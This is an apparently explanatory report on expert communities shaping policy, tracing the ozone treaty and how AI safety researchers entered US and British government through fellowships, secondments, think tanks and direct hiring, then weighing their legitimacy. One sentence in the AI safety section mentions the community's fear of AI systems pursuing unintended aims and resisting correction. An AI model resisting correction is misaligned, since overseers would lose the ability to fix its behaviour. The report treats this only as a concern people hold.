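# Safety-motivated expert communities in government: risks, historical cases and AI policy

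## What a safety-motivated expert community is

A safety-motivated expert community is a network of people with specialist knowledge who want public policy to help prevent a particular kind of harm. The atmospheric scientists who warned about ozone depletion in the 1970s and 1980s belonged to one. The researchers, advocates, funders and officials who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe form another. Members of such communities usually advise governments from outside, but some take government posts and make policy. They give governments knowledge that may be unavailable elsewhere, but they also pursue an aim that voters did not choose.

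Political scientists mostly study these groups under the name "epistemic community". The standard account is that of Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Peter Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

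- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change the outcome;
- notions of validity, meaning standards internal to the group for deciding what counts as good evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

The third feature refers to the group's own standards, which outsiders may be unable to apply. Haas therefore warns that epistemic communities supply consensus but "do not necessarily generate truth".

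### Telling it apart from other groups

Haas sorts neighbouring kinds of group by what their members have in common. In simplified form the sorting looks like this:

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed knowledge | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Profession or discipline | No | Yes | Yes | No |
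| Legislators and agencies | No | No | No | No |

For example, economists are a profession, while the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community because they also agree on the goals of economic policy.

The ozone scientists fit the top row well. Haas notes that even atmospheric scientists employed by companies kept to their scientific beliefs when these conflicted with their employers' immediate interests. Tobacco lobbyists do not fit, although they knew their subject and worked on policy with great discipline. By Haas's test, an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if its causal beliefs collapsed, while an interest group would carry on. The tobacco industry's representatives carried on for decades after the link between smoking and lung cancer was clear.

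The lawyers who campaigned for American car-safety law in the 1960s, of whom Ralph Nader is the best known, are harder to classify. They shared values, a policy aim and the causal belief that the design of cars turned survivable crashes into fatal ones. But that belief rested on work by doctors and engineers, which legal training did not equip the lawyers to test. The lawyers and crash researchers together look like an epistemic community, but the lawyers alone look more like a social movement. Mai'a Cross would more readily count them as an epistemic community, because she argues in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that professionalism, not science, holds such groups together. Judges, diplomats, soldiers and lawyers can therefore all qualify.

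According to Haas, agencies operate largely to preserve their missions and budgets, whereas members of an epistemic community who win agency posts use their leverage to pursue goals they already had. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish these members from ordinary agency staff. Cross suggests asking whether the officials knew each other beforehand, whether they trained together and meet outside work, and whether their committee produces more than its formal job requires.

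These distinctions are less firm than the table suggests. Few groups ever face evidence damaging enough to show whether they would withdraw, and Cross records the objection that members may simply be pursuing their own careers or their country's interests. The broader term, safety-motivated expert community, leaves open how much of what a group claims to know is really knowledge. That is useful for AI, where much of the argument is about the quality of the knowledge.

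### When such communities gain influence

Cross draws on earlier studies to list the conditions that help experts persuade governments. It helps if the issue is new or complex, or if a crisis has left officials unhappy with existing policy. The experts need access to the people who decide. They are better at setting the terms of a debate early on than at changing the final decision, and more persuasive on technical detail than on broad political beliefs. It also helps if they have respected quantitative data, if their rivals are divided, if the subject is natural rather than social, and if their aims fit the beliefs already held within institutions.

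Cross adds to this list the hypothesis that the more internally cohesive a community is, the more influence it will have. She proposes measuring cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and how strong their common culture is. She also disputes the usual emphasis on crises. She argues that uncertainty is the normal condition of international politics, and that a group must earn its standing before a crisis if it wants to be heard during one.

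Cross notes that senior military officials in the European Union will often skip a meeting when their capitals send firm instructions that contradict an existing consensus, and send a deputy to read the instructions out. She offers this as evidence of a strong common culture, and it is, but it also shows the officials avoiding open disagreement. A community that values cohesion this highly may find it easier to persuade others than to correct its own mistakes.

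Experts who hold posts inside government have access to decision-makers from the start. Haas expected that a community that consolidates bureaucratic power within national administrations can make its influence permanent. Critics of the concept had objected that scholars too often take experts' access to decision-makers for granted, and that experts who join political coalitions end up bargaining like everyone else. Cross answers the first objection by pointing out that such communities are often already part of government.

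### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is made up of people mainly concerned about severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Their concerns include criminals or terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and AI systems pursuing aims their makers never intended and resisting correction. The most extreme outcome they fear is human extinction. Some members work in universities and non-profit institutes, and many work at the companies that build the most capable systems. A growing number have gone into government, some through fellowships and secondments.

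The community grew partly out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that took shape around Oxford from about 2009. Its early members gave mostly to charities that fight poverty and disease. Some of them later reasoned that because far more people could live in the future than are alive today, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might do more good than anything else. They came to see AI as one of the biggest risks. Others had worried about machine intelligence before effective altruism existed, and many people in AI safety today have no tie to the movement or want none.

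The main funder of AI safety work outside the companies has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has paid for research, policy institutes, training programmes and the careers of many people in the field. A second large source of funding ended in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, of fraud.

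Other researchers dispute the community's priorities. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others put present harms first, such as discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, the treatment of the workers who label data, and the power of a few large companies. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is hurting now, and flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. People in AI safety answer that a government can work on both, and that waiting for a catastrophe before preparing for it would be absurd. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how capable AI will become and how soon, and partly about which victims should come first, which expertise cannot settle.

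The AI safety community fits the first and last of Haas's four features well, since its members share values and a common policy enterprise. Their causal beliefs only partly overlap. Most think that more capable systems will be harder to control, but they disagree about how likely disaster is and how to prevent it. Some want to stop building such systems, while others want to build them first and more carefully. Members agree even less on how to judge evidence, because the event they fear has not happened and they must weigh theoretical arguments, forecasts, experiments and smaller incidents against each other. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless call the community an epistemic community, in a study that criticizes its habits of thought.

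Within government, these people fit most naturally in a national AI institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain set up the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, here called the US centre, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took a "Super Intelligence" name (CAISSI) in 2026. Institute staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or guiding someone through making a pathogen. They also develop testing methods and report their findings to ministers and officials. When they began, the British and American institutes had no power to block a model's release and depended on companies for access. Such an institute is of little use unless its staff can understand systems that few people understand well.

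### Why governments want them: the ozone case

The best argument for bringing safety-motivated experts into government is that, on some dangers, hardly anyone else has the expertise. A government that excludes them has to rely on the industry's experts or go without.

The ozone case shows what the state can gain from such a community. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy a great many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. A US Senate committee held hearings that December, and its chairman concluded that perhaps no more than a hundred people in the world worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere (Lambright, 2005,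 *NASA and the Environment*). Congress told the space agency NASA to find out more.

Robert Watson took charge of NASA's research programme in 1980. He was a 32-year-old British chemist who had written his doctorate on chlorine chemistry and thought the threat was real. NASA controlled about 70 per cent of federal spending on ozone research. Several countries were then publishing separate scientific assessments, and Watson noticed that policymakers spent their time on the differences between them, so he set out to replace them with a single assessment. He brought in the US weather and oceans agency (NOAA) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) as co-sponsors, and drew 150 scientists from 11 countries to workshops in 1983 and 1984. Some of the guests had little to contribute, but the organisers hoped they would raise interest at home and make the findings harder to dismiss as American.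 The results went straight into treaty talks under Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme.

Watson could also show restraint. In 1984 he sided with industry in asking for more research before any further bans. When a NASA colleague, Donald Heath, told Congress that satellite data showed a 4 per cent loss of ozone worldwide, Watson testified that the evidence did not support Heath's claim, even though the claim would have helped his own cause. He convened an international panel to check the claim. The panel found that Heath's instruments had degraded, but that ground stations showed a real loss of 1.7 to 3 per cent in the northern hemisphere.

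Yet Watson's own agency, NASA, missed a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey reported in May 1985. NASA's satellites had recorded the loss, but its scientists put the readings down to faulty instruments because every model predicted a slow decline. Farman wrote to them about his own data but got no reply.

After the ozone hole became public, having experts in office sped up the response. Watson and Daniel Albritton of NOAA sent 13 scientists to Antarctica under Susan Solomon in 1986, and in 1987 they mounted a $10 million expedition with a converted spy plane. To move so fast, Watson picked the team himself and funded some of the work without peer review. Lee Thomas, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), pressed the Reagan administration to seek a 95 per cent cut in CFCs. The president's science adviser wanted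 to wait, and the administration settled on 50 per cent. Richard Benedick, a senior State Department official at the time, later told the US Senate that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had been adamantly opposed to controls during the talks (Benedick, 2005). *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart that follows Haas's analysis, lists him as a member alongside Watson, Farman, Molina and Rowland.

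In September 1987, before the expedition's results were final, the negotiators agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC production to fall by half by 2000 and allowed for revision as the science developed. Watson and Albritton flew to Montreal and told the delegates what they did and did not know. The following month the expedition's leaders announced that ozone fell where reactive chlorine rose, which pointed firmly to CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000. Experts with a mission stayed on to help run the treaty. Stephen Andersen, for example, was an environmental activist before joining the EPA and, according to Andersen and Sherman, became founding co-chair of the protocol's technology and economics panel.

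The treaty has worked. Every country has ratified it, and ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992.

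In his own study of the case, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas argues that the experts affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, examine DuPont's commercial motives. A fall in American demand for aerosols in the 1970s had left the company with too much capacity and thin profits. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price, but nobody would buy them while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It supported international limits in 1986, partly to avoid harsher rules at home. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise objects to accounts in which states command and companies merely adapt, because the solution was largely technological.

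The two explanations are compatible. DuPont's profits explain why it stopped resisting, but its managers moved when they did because they expected regulation, and the scientists and the EPA had done a good deal to create that expectation. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. The case therefore supports the limited claim that experts with a mission, in the right posts, can help a government act sooner and on better information when other conditions are favourable. Conditions were very favourable for ozone because the harm was measurable, there were few producers, and the biggest of them stood to gain from the solution. Experts on AI have no single quantity to measure, and it is far from clear that the leading companies would profit from strict limits.

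One success also does not show that it is generally safe to give such people power. Haas acknowledged the worry that handing decisions to a specialist elite narrows the public's access to power, and there are other risks. The experts' legitimacy may be weak, because nobody elected them and the people affected by their decisions may have had no say. They may share the same errors, as people with similar training and sources often do, even when nobody presses them to agree. They may be captured, so that their policies favour the industry they oversee or the outlook of their own network and its funders. Their presence in office may provoke a backlash in which opponents try to undo far more than the measure in dispute. What they build may disappear when they leave, or may remain after the reasons for building it have gone.

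## How people from AI safety came to work in government

By 2023 people from the AI safety community were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and the think tanks that advise them. Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that both supporters and critics attributed this largely to Washington's shortage of staff with technical expertise. Britain's government responded to a similar shortage by creating a new body with looser hiring rules.

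There have been five main routes in. They differ in who selects the people, who pays them and who directs their work.

| Route | Who selects | Who pays | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fellowship | The fellowship, then the host office | The fellowship's donors | The host office |
| Secondment under the US Personnel Act | The agency, by agreement with the lender | The agency, the lender or both | The agency |
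| Drafting by think tanks | The think tank | The think tank's funders | The think tank, while officials decide what to use |
| Direct hiring | The agency | The government | The agency |
| British hiring by exception | The institute, on conditions that a regulator sets | The government | The institute |

### Privately funded fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Washington offices. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first group of fellows. In *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.*, an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, one of Horizon's leaders said that fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible host offices about what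 each side wants. Horizon offers one or two years' funding, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a recruitment notice.

Few people outside Washington had heard of the Horizon fellowship programme before Politico's investigation in October 2023. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, on whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied to prepare AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for AI developers. Current and former fellows also worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the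 House and Senate committees with the most influence over AI policy.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies.

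Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Levine declined to say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

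A document from August 2022 complicates these replies. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. The document shows that the funder hoped to attract people who shared its concerns, at least at the start, but not that anyone turned others away. Horizon's later web page about the fellowship no longer had this wording.

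It is much harder to establish what the fellows did. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would draft legislation and educate members of Congress, and photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023. But Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research, and had since joined the permanent staff. The offices had reason to play down outside influence, but no published record contradicts them. The source of a fellow's pay does not show what the fellow advised or whether the senator took the advice.

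A little more evidence comes from Horizon's own profiles of two former fellows, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the agency that administers them. Many people in AI safety favour limits on selling advanced chips to China, so these fellows worked on policies that the community cares about. The article also notes that Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to put American buyers of top chips ahead of foreign ones. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so any link between them is a guess. National security hawks in both parties wanted similar controls for their own reasons.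 A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The programme has grown a good deal since Politico wrote about it. In an early 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service says that more than 80 fellows have taken up full-time placements since 2022 and that it is training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest group so far. These totals include fellows at think tanks, so fewer have worked inside government. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones, which makes it hard to describe Horizon as an arm of one party.

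Its funding also appears to have broadened. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest amount, $11.8 million or about two-fifths of the total, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But some of the rest came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy donors, so the filings do not show who originally gave it.

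Private money also funds government staff outside AI safety. TechCongress sends technologists to work in Congress, and its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that it has placed 130 fellows there, 30 of whom became permanent staff. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, supported people in the Biden White House through Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid an official who later became chief of staff of the White House science office. Horizon differs from these programmes mainly in that its first funder had a definite view about which AI risks matter most.

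### Secondments under the Personnel Act

Federal agencies can also borrow people from other employers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations lend staff to an agency. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, sets out the terms. The agency and the lender sign a written agreement and negotiate how much of the cost the agency will pay, which may be all, some or none. The loan can last up to two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by another two.

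Agencies can arrange these loans without OPM's approval. Each agency decides whether a non-profit organisation qualifies, and once one agency has certified an organisation, any other agency may accept the certification. Borrowed staff must have held a career position at their home organisation for at least 90 days. They may lead projects and assign work, but they may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. They are subject to federal ethics law, which bars them from working on matters in which they or their home organisation have a financial interest. That rule would not stop them from working on a policy that their home organisation favours for non-financial reasons.

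OPM also warns agencies not to use the programme to help people change careers, and says they should not offer borrowed staff permanent posts. This fits awkwardly with Horizon's stated aim of helping professionals move into public service. Bordelon reported that the Act allows non-profits like Horizon to pay fellows in Congress as well as in agencies. OPM's guidance describes only agencies.

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, joined the US centre this way in April 2024, soon after its launch. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) explained that Congress had never authorised or funded the centre, so the Commerce Department had to build it from "couch change" in its budget. He said one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. He was about the fifth person to join, and left in January 2025 to use the rest of his sabbatical.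 He found it "rather strange" that American law lets an outside body pay someone who is legally a full-time government employee.

Reich is also hard to classify. He had sat on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when it gave rise to Open Philanthropy, and he knew many people there. But he had spent much of his career writing about philanthropy as a scholar, and he told his audience that he was not a deeply technical safety researcher. The university that lent him to government had wide interests of its own. A list of "people with ties to effective altruism in government" might well include him, but readers would learn little from it about what he believed or did in office.

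In other secondments, the government pays. Ben Buchanan was working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, when its founding director, Jason Matheny, brought him into the Biden White House under the Personnel Act. Papers released under freedom of information law, described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and that the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, even though CSET got nearly all its money at the time from Open Philanthropy, $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

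The newspaper reports concerns that the arrangement was a conflict of interest, because Buchanan worked on chip export controls that were later supported by Anthropic, an AI company in which Moskovitz was an investor. But it acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The documents establish the contract and the flow of money, but do not show anyone at CSET or Open Philanthropy giving Buchanan instructions.

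Nobody knows how many people from AI safety have used the Personnel Act, because there is no reliable count of its users. GAO, the government's auditor, found in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on the programme. GAO looked at four agencies that it expected to be frequent users and found that borrowed staff made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce in each. It asked OPM to collect better figures, and OPM objected, partly because of the burden on agencies.

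Agencies did not have to report assignments of borrowed staff to OPM, which left room for suspicion. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about these assignments. His letter to the Transportation Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) noted that President Biden's executive order on AI had called for more than 100 actions. The White House reported that agencies had finished all those due within 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest of the work, though his letter also mentioned other explanations, such as giving existing employees extra duties. He was right about the reporting gap, but he was guessing about who did the work, and he asked the agencies for the names that would test his guess.

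### Think tanks that draft policy

Experts can shape policy without taking a government post. The clearest AI example is the role that RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks, played in Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their work to the government, and companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters.

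In December 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in writing the order. According to Best of AI's summary, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, the article relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. In a later letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Cruz cited the article as showing that Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting requirements. The letter is hostile to RAND, but it also includes RAND's milder account, that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

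RAND's contribution to the executive order is well established, and RAND has not denied it, but its extent is disputed. Matheny, who had left the White House to run RAND, told its staff in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action due the following week. RAND has since told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if other people at RAND did the drafting.

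Cruz claims in his letter that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate committee that September. This overlap is weak evidence of RAND's authorship, because people inside the White House already shared many of these ideas. Buchanan, whom Reich describes as one of the order's chief architects, had come from the think tank that Matheny founded. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had been tracking AI risks independently of effective altruists, and that anyone who thought the officials were "somehow being duped" was wrong.

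Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. It gave another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, partly for a technology policy training programme, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Matheny could spend all three grants at his discretion. RAND said that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis.

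Even so, some of its own employees raised concerns at a meeting. Bordelon obtained audio of the meeting and discussed it in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, an interview with Schreckinger (2023). Bordelon did not think it unusual for former White House officials to advise their old colleagues from a think tank, but critics were troubled by the officials' link to an ideological movement and the amount of money it was spending across Washington. Bordelon understood that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the choice of subject. That choice can still matter a great deal, since a think tank with a large grant to study catastrophic risk will produce more proposals about it, whatever its researchers conclude.

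The drafting could also be hard for outsiders to see. In April 2023 Alstott sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of a network of policy groups, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made the request because the draft was unfinished. The executive order imposed reporting duties but not licensing, the plan's main proposal.

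### Direct hiring: the Christiano appointment

An agency can hire an expert and pay the salary itself. Paul Christiano joined the US centre in April 2024, on the same day as Reich, and took charge of developing its tests of advanced models. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, he had led a team at OpenAI working on the alignment of language models, meaning how to make them do what people intend. He had pioneered a method of training models on human judgements of their answers, which is now a standard safety technique. He had also started a project for independent testing of advanced models, which became part of the research organisation METR.

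Christiano's appointment met opposition from staff before it was official. The US centre sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency proud of its careful measurement science. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign because they feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism, and to the related view that the long-term future should take priority, would damage the agency's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly ordered the appointment personally, and one source alleged that officials had rushed it through without telling staff.

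The report relied on at least two anonymous sources. It did not name any objectors or say how many there were, so "revolt" may be too strong a word. A later Ars Technica article, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the story controversial and referred to "rumors" of staff opposition. The Commerce Department said it had picked the best people in their fields.

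Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, took a view between the two camps. Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order had given NIST, and thought the order's tight deadlines made quick hiring a good thing. But Kaushik also sympathised with NIST scientists who worried about testing for hypothetical risks, which was new to the agency, and said it would be a shame if its best people left.

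The government chose, paid and supervised Christiano, but some colleagues reportedly still doubted that he could be impartial. Private money cannot explain that complaint. Objections to the community's presence in government are partly about its members' beliefs, and removing private funding would not address that concern.

### Britain: a new institute and an exception to the rules

The British government relied less on outside salaries and more on changing its own recruitment. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes how this happened. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, to focus its work on the most advanced models. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and announced the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November. The taskforce then became the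 institute, and dozens of researchers joined.

Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from AI safety research. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and OpenAI, became chief technology officer and later also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new posts as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She was also to take up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, while holding these government posts.

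British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in fair and open competition, overseen by an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission. The AI Safety Institute used this route in January 2024, when it advertised jobs on the public Civil Service Jobs website, including one leading tests for loss of human control over AI. But the law also allows the Commission to except some appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments, secondments and appointments for highly specialist skills. The Commission must approve in advance any exception at the second senior pay band or above.

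In 2024 the institute asked for a faster way to hire. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people the institute wanted were used to starting a job within about a week of applying. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued that the team had to be set up quickly and that the necessary skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission agreed to try "class approvals", under which it approved several appointments of an agreed type at once, before the institute knew whom it would appoint.

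Under class approvals, candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report regularly on whom it had appointed. When the pilot went well, the regulator raised the number of exceptions that DSIT could make, and it has since extended the method to other organisations. Leung said the process let the institute "compete successfully" for experts in demand worldwide. This account comes from the regulator and the body it regulates, both of which had reason to call the scheme a success. But it is clear about the terms, which let the institute hire faster in return for reporting to an outside body.

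The arrangement also produced a kind of public record that the US Personnel Act does not. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people to whom the institute gave temporary 24-month appointments on senior pay. They include the head of alignment, the head of testing, the chief information security officer and several software engineers. The list omits more junior appointments and people whose names the government withheld.

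Even this record does not show how many of them belong to the AI safety community. A head of alignment probably shares its concerns, but a software engineer may just have wanted an interesting job. In 2023 Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but gave no figures. The community's influence at the institute is clear from its leaders' backgrounds, but no published count in Britain or the United States shows what share of institute staff belong to it.

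## Legitimacy: by what right experts shape policy

The AI safety community clearly has some say over decisions that bind people who never chose it, even if the number of its members in government is unknown. Whether it has any right to that say is a question of legitimacy that would arise even if every member in office were competent and honest.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf says that an argument for a government's legitimacy must show that people have a moral duty to obey its binding decisions even when they would have preferred something else. He sorts such arguments into two kinds, using phrases from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, so decisions should start from what the public wants. Output legitimacy comes from government for the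 people, so decisions should serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals and markets cannot. Output legitimacy also depends on limits, such as rights and independent courts, that stop a majority from abusing everyone else.

This leaves out everything that happens between the vote and the result. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) fills the gap with "throughput" legitimacy, which this report calls process legitimacy. Schmidt judges it by whether the processes of government work well, whether officials have to answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they reached a decision, and whether they consulted anyone beyond their own circle.

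Scholars often assume that public participation (input) and good results (output) can make up for each other. Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that even a flawless procedure cannot make up for a bad policy or a lack of voter consent, but a corrupt or secretive one can discredit a policy that is otherwise sound and popular.

Expert communities usually justify their influence on policy by its results. The ozone scientists could do so with some confidence only in hindsight, because the Antarctic ozone layer took decades to show a clear recovery, so governments in 1987 had to judge them on other grounds. AI safety experts may never have clear results to point to, because if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether their policies prevented one. Schmidt and Wood argue that the decision-making process matters most when results are uncertain in the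 short term and voters are far from the decision, and both conditions hold for AI.

A legal arrangement can still lack legitimacy. A researcher's secondment may comply with the Personnel Act while critics object that a private donor chose which problem the government would have staff to work on. Popularity is also a poor guide to legitimacy. Scharpf's test matters most when people dislike a decision, as many dislike their taxes, and a poll that finds wide concern about AI does not settle who should write the rules. Being right does not confer authority either. Robert Watson was right about CFCs, but his standing to advise the treaty negotiators came from his public post and from an assessment that other scientists could check, so he would have had the same standing if CFCs had turned out not to damage the ozone layer.

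### Why elected leaders delegate to people with a cause

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, explain why it can be rational for politicians to give power to officials whose goals differ from their own. Their mathematical model has a legislature and two types of official. "Slackers" care only about pay and effort. "Zealots" also care about policy, and their ideal policy differs from the legislature's.

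Any official can become an expert with effort, but much of the expertise, such as knowing how an agency works, is worth less in other jobs. Outside employers also pay better than the government does, and the legislature cannot offer a bonus for learning. A slacker, who does not care about policy, therefore learns nothing and soon leaves. A zealot, who does care, will learn the job and stay if the legislature rewards expertise with discretion, meaning freedom to choose policy within a set range. Gailmard and Patty write that the legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all", because only officials with an agenda find it worthwhile to become experts.

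The legislature should grant officials no discretion if their aims are too far from its own, or if the subject involves so little uncertainty that expertise adds nothing. Officials will not invest in expertise if they expect to lose their jobs soon. More surprisingly, they may not invest if zealots are very common, because each zealot can leave for better pay and trust the next one to do the work.

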